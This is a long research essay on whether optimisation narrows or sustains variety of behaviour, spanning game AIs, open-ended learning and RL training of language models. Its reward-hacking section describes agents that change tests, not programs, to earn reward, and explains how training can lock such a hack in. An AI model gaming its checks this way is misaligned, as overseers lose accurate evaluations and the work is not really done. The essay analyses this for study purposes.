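Unlike the game Rabin invented to prove a theorem, *Magic: The Gathering* is a card game people play for fun. Two players each build a deck by choosing from more than 20,000 different cards, then use their decks to fight each other. *Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete* (Churchill, Biderman and Herrick, 2019) proves that no program can work out who will win in every case, even when neither player has any choices left.

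They did this by building a Turing machine out of cards. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape divided into cells. At each step it reads the symbol in one cell, then follows fixed rules to replace the symbol and move left or right. In the card version, each creature represents a cell. The creature's type, such as Elf or Demon, stands for the symbol. Its toughness shows how far the cell is from the one the machine is reading, and its colour shows which side it is on.

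1. Alice plays a card that weakens every creature, which kills the one the machine is reading because it has the lowest toughness.
2. The death triggers one of 36 other cards, each of which serves as one rule of the machine. It creates a new creature whose type is the new symbol and whose colour gives the direction of movement.
3. Alice's next cards strengthen the creatures on one side relative to those on the other, which has the effect of moving the tape by one cell.

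*Magic* has cards that change the words on other cards, and Churchill and colleagues use these to write the 36 rules. The machine they build can run any computer program, and Alice wins if and only if that program stops. A method for predicting the winner would therefore solve the halting problem. The construction uses tournament-legal decks and doesn't depend on luck or hidden cards. A follow-up, *Magic: the Gathering is as Hard as Arithmetic* (2020), shows that even an imaginary device that solved the halting problem could not always find the best move.

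The 2019 proof gives only limited support to the view that optimised agents will behave in varied ways. Once the machine is running, the rules force every move. No general method can predict the result, but Alice repeats the same short cycle of cards for as long as the game lasts, and her opponent does nothing. The difficult decision comes earlier, when a player has to choose whether to enter such a position without knowing who would win, and the player might choose to win in some other way instead.

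### Whether an optimiser would meet such problems

The sceptic replied to the argument from undecidability that hard cases may be very rare, that an agent can often avoid them, and that some aren't worth solving. The *Magic* construction, for example, needs dozens of specially altered cards, so players are unlikely to arrive at it by accident. No method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop, but programmers can write programs that obviously do. A maximiser could likewise prefer factories whose behaviour it can predict.

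To make the argument work, the defender would have to find an endless family of undecidable questions whose answers affect how many paperclips the maximiser can make. Avoiding the questions, or guessing as Ben can in Rabin's game, would have to lose more paperclips than answering them. The work of answering them would also have to be varied. If the best approach were to run one search program on more and more computers, the maximiser might keep behaving the same way even if the mathematics were endless.

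The defender gave Busy Beaver as an example of a game in which he expected perfect play to be interesting. Players look for the program of a given size that runs longest before stopping. No single method finds the winner for every size, so larger sizes may keep requiring new ideas. An agent that wanted only Busy Beaver records would always have a reason to do new mathematics. Paperclip production has no obvious connection to undecidable problems.

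The sceptic also has to show that the gains from hard cases would eventually run out. His point that people often get around impossibility results makes his conclusion plausible, but it doesn't establish this. Even if most cases are easy, a maximiser with enormous resources might gain from a few hard ones for a very long time.

A decidable problem, if large enough, could also occupy an optimiser for longer than the stars will last. Whether or not the problem is decidable, the optimiser needs some reason to keep working on new problems instead of using the best method it already has.

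### Algorithms that look for variety

Most learning algorithms keep whatever brings them closest to a goal. This can fail when the way to a good solution leads through worse ones. For example, a robot that gets credit for being near the exit of a maze may stay in a dead end beside the exit, because leaving the dead end would first take it further away.

Novelty search ignores the goal. It tests many controllers for the robot, records what each one does, such as where the robot finishes, and compares the result with an archive of earlier behaviour. It then makes small changes to the controllers whose behaviour was least like anything in the archive, and tests the results. After a few controllers have reached the dead end, reaching it again earns nothing, so the search has to move on. As Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, novelty search first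 proved itself on mazes of this deceptive kind and on two-legged walking. (This Wang is not the one who led the attacks on KataGo.)

Novelty search rewards new behaviour regardless of quality, while quality-diversity algorithms search for solutions that are both different and good. The standard one is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015.

1. The designers choose a few features that describe behaviour, such as how much a robot uses each leg, and divide the possible combinations into cells.
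2. The algorithm changes an existing solution at random and tests the result, measuring its features and its performance, such as how far the robot walks.
3. If the cell for those features is empty, the new solution takes it. If not, the new solution has to perform better than the one already there.
4. The algorithm repeats the second and third steps until the designers stop it.

Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, illustrate MAP-Elites with animals. A single contest for speed would eliminate every ant, but separate contests can produce both fast ants and fast cheetahs. But MAP-Elites keeps ants and cheetahs apart only if the designers choose features that distinguish them, so it preserves the kinds of variety that people decided in advance to look for.

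### Hide-and-seek

If opponents keep changing the task, agents may develop new behaviour without any reward for novelty. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* with a simulated game of hide-and-seek. Each team had one to three agents, in an arena with walls, boxes and two ramps. Agents could push objects and lock them in place. The hiders scored a point each moment they were all out of sight and lost one when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' score was the reverse, and neither team got a reward for touching a box.

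The agents trained by self-play and went through six stages. The table shows roughly how many games they had played when each strategy appeared.

| Strategy | Games played |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| Hiders build shelters by locking boxes together | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters | 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the arena first | 110 million |
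| Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before they build | After the seekers learn to ride boxes |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Agents can ride a box because the simulation lets them push themselves along while holding the box and standing on top of it. This resembles a glitch used by speedrunners, except that the hiders could respond to it, unlike anything in a single-player game.

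No new strategy appeared after the sixth stage. Baker and colleagues say that the possible strategies in this environment are limited and that play probably won't go beyond the six they found. Once the hiders have locked every object, the seekers have nothing left to use. The seekers still win some games because one or two hiders often don't have time to lock everything, but these wins don't involve a new strategy.

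The number of stages also depended on the designers' choices. The arena's walls and objects varied from game to game, and fewer strategies appeared when Baker and colleagues reduced this randomness. The designers also made agents lose ten points for straying too far outside the play area, to keep the agents' behaviour within reasonable bounds.

A separate experiment trained agents without the game, rewarding them for reaching situations they had rarely been in. They moved boxes a lot when the reward counted only the boxes' positions. When it also counted other details, such as the boxes' rotation and speed, they moved the boxes much less, presumably because they could find new situations without doing anything we would call interesting. A direct reward for novelty therefore worked only when people had chosen what should count as new, which wasn't necessary with competition.

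### Environments that change with the agent

In hide-and-seek, the opponents change but the kinds of objects and the rules don't. POET also creates new environments. Wang and colleagues tested it with a simulated two-legged walker on terrain with gaps, stumps and rough ground. The algorithm begins with flat ground and one untrained walker, then repeats three steps.

1. It makes random changes to terrains that walkers can already handle. It keeps new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and prefers those least like earlier terrains.
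2. It trains each walker on its own terrain.
3. It tries walkers on one another's terrains, and if a visitor does better than the resident, the visitor's controller replaces the resident's.

The third step had an unexpected benefit on flat ground. The first walker learned to shuffle along in a crouch, which was good enough to get to the end, and further training on flat ground didn't change its gait. A copy on a new terrain with small stumps kept tripping and eventually learned to stand up. When POET transferred this controller back to flat ground, it became faster and used less energy. After equal amounts of training, the upright walker scored 349 there and the crouching one 309.

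Ordinary training failed on the hardest terrains that POET solved. The researchers counted a terrain as solved if the walker reached the end with at least 230 points. On three of these terrains, the best of five ordinary training runs on each scored 18, 40 and 14. These walkers had learned to stop in front of obstacles, because falling lost them 100 points. The researchers also trained walkers on a series of gradually harder terrains leading directly to the target terrain, using the same amount of computation as POET. This often worked for the easiest group of terrains but not for the two harder groups.

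Both comparisons are somewhat biased towards POET because it had already solved the target terrains. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee a solution to a terrain chosen in advance. The comparison with transfers switched off is stronger evidence. In that version, POET solved none of the terrains in the most difficult group, so the benefit came from sharing skills between environments and not just from creating them.

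DeepMind's XLand does something similar on a larger scale. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes it as a three-dimensional environment that generates worlds and multiplayer games. The agents trained in generations, and each generation learned partly from the best agent of the previous one. They became competent at many games they had not practised, without human demonstrations.

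Neither system seems able to produce new behaviour for ever. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) expect POET to level off once its walkers can handle every terrain its settings allow. They report that AdA, an agent trained in a later version of XLand with 25 billion possible tasks, began to show less novelty after about a month. They blame the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network. The number of tasks is therefore a poor guide to how long new behaviour will keep appearing, because billions of tasks may require only a modest number of skills.

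### A definition that depends on the observer

Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new and interesting. Hughes and colleagues try to make this precise. An observer watches a system produce a sequence of things, such as aircraft designs or versions of a Go program, and tries to predict later ones. Let *L*(*t*, *T*) be the observer's average error in predicting item number *T* after seeing the first *t* items. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

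- **Novelty.** For every *t* and every later item *T*, some item *T*′ after *T* is harder to predict: *L*(*t*, *T*′) > *L*(*t*, *T*).
- **Learnability.** Seeing more items always makes a given later item easier to predict: if *t* < *t*′ < *T*, then *L*(*t*′, *T*) < *L*(*t*, *T*).

In the simplest case, the error equals *T* − *t*, the number of steps from the last item seen to the one being predicted. The error grows as the observer predicts further ahead and shrinks as the observer sees more items.

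Hughes and colleagues apply the definition to a television that shows random static and find that it isn't open-ended. The observer first learns how often each shade appears, but after that no picture is harder to predict than any other, so the static is no longer novel. The television still isn't open-ended if someone keeps switching to new channels with unrelated kinds of noise, because each channel may surprise the observer but teaches them nothing useful about the next.

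Read literally, though, the definition includes some dull systems. Suppose a walker tosses a coin to decide whether each step goes left or right. The best prediction of any future position is the present one, and the average squared error is exactly *T* − *t*, so the walk meets both conditions. Yet, like a Lévy walk, it follows one fixed rule for ever. Hughes and colleagues suggest that it may help in practice to subtract an estimate of the error that no observer could avoid, which would reduce the error for this walk to zero.

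The definition also makes open-endedness depend on the observer. In one of the paper's examples, a system designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn anything from the designs, while a human engineering student finds them new and instructive. A superintelligent alien might understand them perfectly and find nothing new. Successive versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, surprised human experts, who also learned from them. An observer who knew the perfect strategy for Go and judged each version by its results against that strategy would never find one novel. For an average player, the program at some point becomes too strange to learn from.

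This explains part of the disagreement about maximisers. One person could find a maximiser's activity open-ended and another could find it repetitive, and both could be right about their own experience. The definition also applies to a sequence of changing versions. Once AlphaGo stops training, it can still play new games, but it produces no new versions. A maximiser that has stopped learning would be in the same position.

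### Programs written by a foundation model

POET's designers had to specify what kinds of terrain were possible, and MAP-Elites needs people to choose the features that distinguish solutions. Dharna and colleagues gave some of this work to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a foundation model (a large AI model trained on huge amounts of text and code). They asked it to write programs to play a chasing game called Car Tag. The pursuer is faster but can't turn sharply, while the evader can turn freely. The pursuer has 1,000 time steps to catch the evader.

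The researchers compared four methods, each of which produced 250 programs per side. The plain method keeps one program per side and prompts the model to improve it after each contest. The novelty method prompts for programs unlike the existing ones and keeps those that the model classifies as new, however badly they play. The quality-diversity method also keeps new programs, but if a program is too similar to an existing one, it keeps only the better of the two. The fourth method, a control, prompts for new programs without giving the model the results of earlier ones.

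The novelty and quality-diversity methods covered more kinds of program than the other methods. Some pursuers predicted the evader's path statistically, and others searched possible future moves. One idea for an evader was to invent an imaginary target and hide beside it. The quality-diversity method scored highest on a measure that combines variety with strength.

However, its best programs were not clearly stronger than those of the other methods. The plain method found the top-rated evader, and even the control produced a pursuer that beat two designed by people. The differences between the champions were not statistically significant. Dharna and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had already learned good solutions from textbooks and public code, so finding them took little searching.

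Some of the measured variety may also reflect differences in code rather than behaviour. The measure converts each program's text into numbers and counts how many regions of a map the programs fill, but two programs with different code can steer in almost the same way. The published examples of chases do look different from one another, but they are a selection. The best evaders also used a simple strategy of estimating where the pursuer would be next and moving away from it.

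In the 2026 Digital Red Queen experiments, by contrast, the search found weaker Core War programs without MAP-Elites. Preserving variety therefore helped in Core War, where a good program had to cope with a growing set of opponents, but made no clear difference to the champions in Car Tag.

### Where the variety comes from

Players of online games call the strategies that currently win most often the "meta". When too many players settle on the same strategy, the company that runs the game may release a patch that weakens it or strengthens the alternatives, which gives players a reason to experiment again. The sceptic objects that variety depends on designers who keep intervening or who let agents compute without penalty.

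The table applies this objection to the experiments.

| System | What supplied new tasks | What limited the variety |
|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek | The opposing team | The objects and rules of the arena |
| POET | Random changes to terrain, which the algorithm filtered | The range of possible terrains |
| XLand's later version | A generator of tasks | The richness of the tasks and the size of the network |
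| Car Tag | Opposing programs and requests for new ones | Unknown, because each run stopped at 250 programs per side |

In every row, the agents faced no penalty for computation inside the game. A larger neural network would not have made a POET walker tire sooner, although each main run used 256 processor cores for about ten days. Two of the Car Tag methods were designed to seek novelty directly, and POET favours unfamiliar terrain. The objection is therefore mostly right about these systems. But variety doesn't always depend on unpenalised computation, since parasites and cheaters appeared in Tierra even though every instruction used up processor time.

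Hide-and-seek is the best counterexample to the claim that someone has to keep intervening. The designers built the arena but added nothing during training, and the agents were never rewarded for novelty. The hiders locked the ramps away from the seekers, much as a game company removes an item that is too powerful. Rivals can stop one another's tricks from working, but only while they have an effective reply, whereas a game company can add new content when the old possibilities run out.

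In nature, the task also changes without a designer. Wang and colleagues point out that evolution created both trees with hard-to-reach leaves and the giraffes that reach them, and that it has kept producing new forms for more than a billion years. This is the strongest evidence that a process can remain open-ended for a very long time. But evolution has no single goal and no final winner. The sceptic also noted that some of evolution's greatest successes are viruses, parasites and beetles, and he expected a maximiser's machines to settle into one lasting form, like the trilobites. For a learner with one goal, a changing world can renew exploration without requiring new behaviour, as in drifting bandits.

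An optimiser might also create variety because variety helps it search. One POET walker learned a better way to cross flat ground only because another had practised among stumps. AlphaZero players with different styles won more games as a team. An agent whose only goal was to make paperclips could have the same reason to test unusual designs and keep some that weren't yet the best.

This reason applies only while the search can still find improvements. In POET's three main runs, about half of the attempts to replace a resident walker with a better visitor succeeded. That rate is high, but the algorithm kept adding new terrains on which the residents had had little practice, whereas the walker on the flat ground had to learn to stand up only once.

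## Language-model agents: what training does to variety

In the Car Tag experiments, GPT-4o could write good programs almost at once because it had learned from so much human work. The most capable general agents of 2025 and 2026 are also language models, and their training starts the same way. A developer first trains a neural network to predict human text, which produces a base model. A base model gives every possible next word a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so it answers the same question in many different ways, some of them very bad. The developer then trains it with rewards to give good answers more often. Comparing models before and after this second stage shows how optimisation affects the variety of a general agent's behaviour.

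The reward for conversation and creative writing usually depends on which of two answers people prefer. In mathematics and programming, software can determine the reward by checking a final answer or running tests on a program, which researchers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

### Rewards with a penalty for change

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. Let *π*₀(*y*) be the probability that the base model gives answer *y*, *π*(*y*) the probability after training, and *R*(*y*) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

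Σ *π*(*y*) *R*(*y*) − *β* Σ *π*(*y*) ln(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)).

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which also appeared in the bandit formula. It measures how far the trained model has moved from the base model, and *β* sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose we move a tiny amount of probability from answer *a* to answer *b*. For each unit moved, the average reward changes by *R*(*b*) − *R*(*a*), and the penalty changes by *β* times the difference between ln(*π*(*b*)/*π*₀(*b*)) and ln(*π*(*a*)/*π*₀(*a*)). At the best policy, no such move helps, so the two changes must be equal for every pair of answers. This means that *R*(*y*) − *β* ln(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)) has the same value for every answer, which gives

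*π*(*y*) ∝ *π*₀(*y*) × *e*^(*R*(*y*)/*β*).

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that this optimum is unique and leaves some probability on every answer the base model could give. The penalty therefore favours randomising even in a fixed environment, but the probability of some answers can be extremely small. The table shows what happens to two answers that start equally likely if one earns 0.1 more reward.

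| *β* | Odds in favour of the better answer | Its share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10^43 to 1 | practically 100% |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this is one of the main reasons trained models repeat themselves. "Mode collapse" is the usual name for losing all but a few kinds of answer. If the penalty is weak, a slight preference for one style of joke can remove the others.

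If two answers earn the same reward, the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. Suppose a base model solves a problem by algebra 8% of the time and by geometry 2% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. If only correct answers earn a reward and *β* is small, the trained model will use algebra about 80% of the time and geometry 20%. The ratio is still four to one, and the model has lost only its mistakes. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes this as a bias because algebra gains 72 percentage points and geometry only 18, but those gains are also four to one. If the base model preferred algebra by a thousand to one, training would preserve that ratio too, and weakening the penalty wouldn't raise geometry's share of the correct answers.

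### How equally good answers disappear

Many training runs leave out the penalty. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows that every model that always answers correctly then gets the same maximum score, whether it produces one solution or a thousand. The training objective doesn't favour any of these models over the others, just as a perfect tic-tac-toe player has no reason to prefer one opening move to another. The details of training therefore determine which solutions the model still produces afterwards.

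In GRPO, a common training method, the model answers each question several times. Training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. It can't reinforce a solution that doesn't appear in the group. If the model can solve a problem with algebra or geometry but uses geometry only 1% of the time, a group of eight answers will include a geometry solution about 8% of the time. When the group doesn't include one, training tends to make algebra more likely and geometry less likely.

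Lochab and colleagues calculate that the more common of two correct solutions tends to increase its lead, and to do so faster as the lead grows, whereas *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) finds that GRPO keeps the ratio between them the same on average, but that nothing restores the ratio after chance has changed it. On either account, a model can lose correct solutions by chance.

Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated this with 300 possible answers. (This is not the Li of the xiangqi study.) Forty answers were correct, 20 for each of two methods, and each method started with about 48% of the probability. Although both methods earned the same reward, their probabilities drifted apart, usually further when the model gave fewer answers per step.

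A larger set of 900 runs included some in which one method started with fewer answers than the other. In 832 of the 900 runs, one of the methods became so rare within 1,000 steps that the model would use it less than once per group on average. Only 2.6% of those methods recovered in the next 200 steps. The simulation treats each answer separately, though. A real model that stops using geometry on one problem may keep practising it on others, so it might lose the method more slowly.

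This kind of narrowing tells us nothing about which method is best, since luck decides the outcome, as with Rothschild's shops.

### Solving fewer problems in many attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

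Training can raise a model's score at *k* = 1 and lower it at large *k*. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. Its average score is 5% with one attempt per problem and over 99% with a hundred. If training raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second, its average score is 45% with one attempt and 50% with a hundred.

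Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

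Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved on a school-level test. They found at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 problems for the base model and 23 of 25 for the trained model. Making the trained model's word choice as random as the base model's didn't close the gap in the result.

Pass@*k* is an indirect measure of variety, because a model could lose nine of its ten ways to solve a problem and still get full marks. But pass@*k* results show that optimising for the first attempt can make a model lose abilities.

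Training with this kind of reward also has trouble adding abilities. If every attempt at a problem fails, no answer scores above the group's average, and the model learns nothing from the reward. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get round this by teaching the model worked solutions. In each of three rounds, they taught it solutions to 20 problems that it had solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, then returned to ordinary reward training. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reward training alone lowered it by 0.5 points. However, the new methods came from a teacher. Yue and colleagues had likewise found that a model could solve more problems than its base model after learning from a stronger model's solutions.

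Some models have improved without a teacher:

- *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that a trained model with 32 billion parameters stayed ahead of its base model on competition mathematics however many attempts they had. A smaller model did not. On a type of logic puzzle that is probably rarer in human text, both sizes solved more problems than their base models.
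- *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave a model a search tool. Reward training helped it solve a few more questions that required one search to decide what to look for next, but made no difference to pure reasoning problems.
- *Scaling Up RL* (2025) trained a small model for unusually long and periodically reset the model that the penalty refers to, so the original no longer held it back. Its scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles, though higher scores don't by themselves show that its solutions became more varied.

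Training often, but not always, narrows what a model can do. All the models in these comparisons are far smaller than the leading commercial agents. If training generally narrows larger models less, as it did in the competition mathematics test, the results may exaggerate how much it narrows the leading agents.

### Does performance use up variety?

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), by Cui, Zhang and colleagues, measured the entropy of word choice in eleven models from four families, all trained without a penalty, as Tomašev and colleagues did for AlphaZero's openings. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual improvement.

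The relationship between performance *R* and entropy *H* closely followed the formula

*R* = −*a* *e*^*H* + *b*,

where *a* and *b* are constants for each model. Since *e*^*H* is the effective number of choices, performance improves in a straight line as that number falls. It can't fall below 1, so the formula predicts a ceiling of *b* − *a*.

Cui and colleagues attribute the fall in variety to training mostly rewarding words that were already likely. Rewarding a likely word concentrates the probabilities further, while rewarding an unlikely word spreads them out.

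The rate at which the models seem to exchange variety for performance depends on the training method, so this result supports the sceptic less strongly than it first appears to. The researchers limited how much training could change the model's use of the words most responsible for the fall in entropy. Once entropy under ordinary training had levelled off, entropy under their method was still more than ten times as high. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running the method, reports average scores 2.0 points higher than with ordinary GRPO for a model with 7 billion parameters and 6.4 points higher for one with 32 billion. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also questions whether entropy directly affects performance, since earlier findings conflict.

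This kind of entropy measures variety in words rather than ideas. A model can give "so" and "therefore" similar probabilities at every step and still produce the same proof each time.

### Similar answers from different models

Creative questions have no single correct answer, so we might expect models to answer them with more variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) put 100 open-ended questions, based on real chatbot conversations, to more than 70 language models. Each model answered each question 50 times. The researchers converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured how similar the lists were. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8, whereas answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

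Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise phone cases. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a page about success and wealth.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object to the comparison with unrelated questions because any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and some vocabulary. (Rylan Schaeffer is not the Schaeffer who solved checkers.) When they compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do repeat themselves, but less than the original comparison suggests.

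Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, while others compared it to sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people today would give the same answer. The researchers tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

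Neither study compares models before and after reward training, so neither shows how much of the similarity comes from optimisation. The agreement between models suggests that shared causes matter more than chance here. If good answers disappeared only by chance, separately trained models would often keep different ones. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and training on text written by other models as possible causes.

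Human judges could be another shared cause. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) explains that judges tend to favour answers to which base models assign high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more judgements doesn't remove this bias, and under the penalised-reward formula even a small bias can have a large effect. The paper also reports that models trained to imitate examples, without rewards, can be less or more varied than those examples.

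### Ways to keep the variety

The penalised-reward formula also suggests a remedy. Two good answers become equally likely if the one that was *k* times rarer in the base model gets an extra reward of *β* ln *k*. With *β* = 0.01 and *k* = 100, that is only about 0.046. GX-Chen and colleagues use this idea to raise the rewards of good but unusual answers, and report more variety with no loss of quality.

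Other methods also reward variety. Lochab and colleagues shift training towards correct answers that the model rarely gives, which raised pass@64 by up to 10 percentage points on one mathematics competition. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) rewards answers that are both good and different. Its two models scored 7.62 and 10.16 points higher than with GRPO when given 128 attempts, and 3.51 and 1.90 points higher with one attempt. The extra exploration seems to have helped the models find better solutions, as it did for the walkers in POET.

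Li and colleagues save a varied set of correct answers from the base model. They train the model on a saved answer again only if it has become less likely than the base model to give that answer. Their smaller model averaged 46.9% with eight attempts, compared with 45.4% for GRPO, and the scores with one attempt were almost the same. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several more methods, including one that selects rare but high-quality answers as training examples.

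Users can also ask for variety without retraining the model. In verbalized sampling, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picks one at random using those probabilities. Asking for all the answers without probabilities may work as well. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the answers to a set of simple questions when it could list up to 100, and 87.2% when it also had to state probabilities. Much of the variety is therefore still in the model, even if it gives the same answer whenever someone asks for only one.

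Schaeffer and colleagues got more modest results when they told models to write as a poet known for startling images. One measure of the answers' spread nearly tripled, and the most common idea became less dominant. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

Most of the variety these methods preserve originally came from people. In the penalised-reward formula, an answer with zero probability in the base model keeps zero probability after training, and the base model learned its probabilities mainly from human text. AlphaZero, which learned without human games, is better evidence of what rewards alone can produce.

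### Language models in games

Models from different developers seem to differ more in how they play games than in the metaphors they write. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Alloui-Cros entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, alongside standard programs such as tit for tat. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that defected. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, and so did very badly against hostile opponents.

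The models also wrote nearly 32,000 explanations of their moves, which covered how long the match might last and what the opponent was likely to do. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that this reasoning affected the models' choices. However, models may have learned about tit for tat from their training text, so it is hard to tell new reasoning from remembered advice in a familiar game.

An earlier paper, *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), also reports differences between models given the same game and instructions, with Llama 3 playing more exploitatively than the others tested.

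These differences only partly support the case for variety. Payne and Alloui-Cros call them "strategic fingerprints" because they persist, which makes each model fairly predictable even though the group is varied. The styles also weren't equally successful. If developers trained all their models to win these tournaments, the overly cooperative style would probably disappear. Several styles could still survive if each did best against different opponents.

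Public tests mostly rank language models by their results. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes one called GTBench, whose ten games include tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Kuhn poker. Perfect Kuhn poker players can bet differently and still get the same average result, so a ranking would not show the difference. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules agents have to work out, have the same limitation. Researchers would have to compare the moves of successful agents to find out whether they solve these games in different ways.

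### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way its designers didn't intend. An agent that has to make a program pass its tests might change the tests instead of fixing the program. Like a speedrunner using a glitch, the agent meets the goal as written but skips the work the goal was supposed to require. Reward hacking also makes agents harder to evaluate. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, raised the problem in a June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider its own figures for the model robust.

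A successful hack can remove a lot of variety. Suppose a model has many different honest ways to solve a task, each with a reward of 0.9, and a hack with a reward of 1 that it uses 1% of the time. With *β* = 0.01, the formula multiplies the odds of the hack by 22,000, so the model ends up using it more than 99% of the time and rarely produces any of the honest solutions.

But rewards can reinforce the trick only after the model finds it during training, which may take some ingenuity. A trick may also work on only one type of task, in which case an agent with many tasks would need many tricks. Developers can close the loopholes they notice, much as a game company patches a glitch, and the agent then has to find an honest solution or another loophole.

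*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* associates low entropy with repetitive answers and reward hacking. It advises developers to watch for entropy, the variety of phrases and the spread of rewards all falling at the same time. These signs can't identify hacking on their own, because a model that is getting better at its intended task may show them too.

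## From games to a very capable optimiser

A speedrunner who finds a working glitch and a language model that finds a working hack both stop looking for other methods. We need five premises to conclude that an AI acting in the whole world would do the same. The table compares these premises for chess, an AI with no rivals, and several competing AIs.

| Premise | Chess | An AI with no rivals | Several competing AIs |
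|---|---|---|---|
| The rules are fixed and known | True | Physics is probably fixed, but the AI has to discover parts of it | The same, and each AI also has to guess what its rivals can do |
| The goal is simple and final | True of the game, but arguably not of the program | Depends on what training produced | Selection may also change the goals |
| Best methods exist and an agent can find them | They exist, but nobody has found them for the whole game | Likely for single tasks such as smelting, unclear for the whole plan | The best method may depend on what rivals do |
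| Nothing outside forces change | Only the opponent does | Mostly true, since stars age predictably | False while rivals can still hurt one another |
| Every copy breaks ties the same way | True of one program with fixed settings, but not of different programs | Possible if all copies share a rule | Unlikely |

### Rules that are fixed but not known

The rules of chess are fixed and fit on a few pages. The laws of physics may be just as fixed, but people don't know all of them, and an AI would have to learn the rest. The forum post *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* (ANI is artificial narrow intelligence, such as a chess program) argues that people still know enough to recognise most of what an AI would build. AlphaZero, for example, rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries and found no shortcut to victory. A paperclip maximiser would likewise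 choose cheap metals, build near sources of energy and ore, and exploit economies of scale, as manufacturers do now.

Several readers thought chess was too easy an example. One pointed out that Go programs adopted openings people had considered bad. Yudkowsky replied that stronger minds have a larger advantage in complicated and poorly understood domains. He said a superintelligence couldn't beat a short program at tic-tac-toe, whereas modern Russia could easily conquer the eleventh-century world. He placed chess between the two, but much closer to tic-tac-toe. Another reader doubted the Russian example, since tanks depend on a modern economy, and 200 people with only modern knowledge might not conquer anyone.

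Another reader argued that nature contains a hidden shortcut, even if chess does not. Living cells are already microscopic machines that build copies of themselves, so a maximiser might use similar machines instead of ordinary factories. Such technology would surprise people, but it could also make the maximiser duller, because one self-copying machine could replace many different industries.

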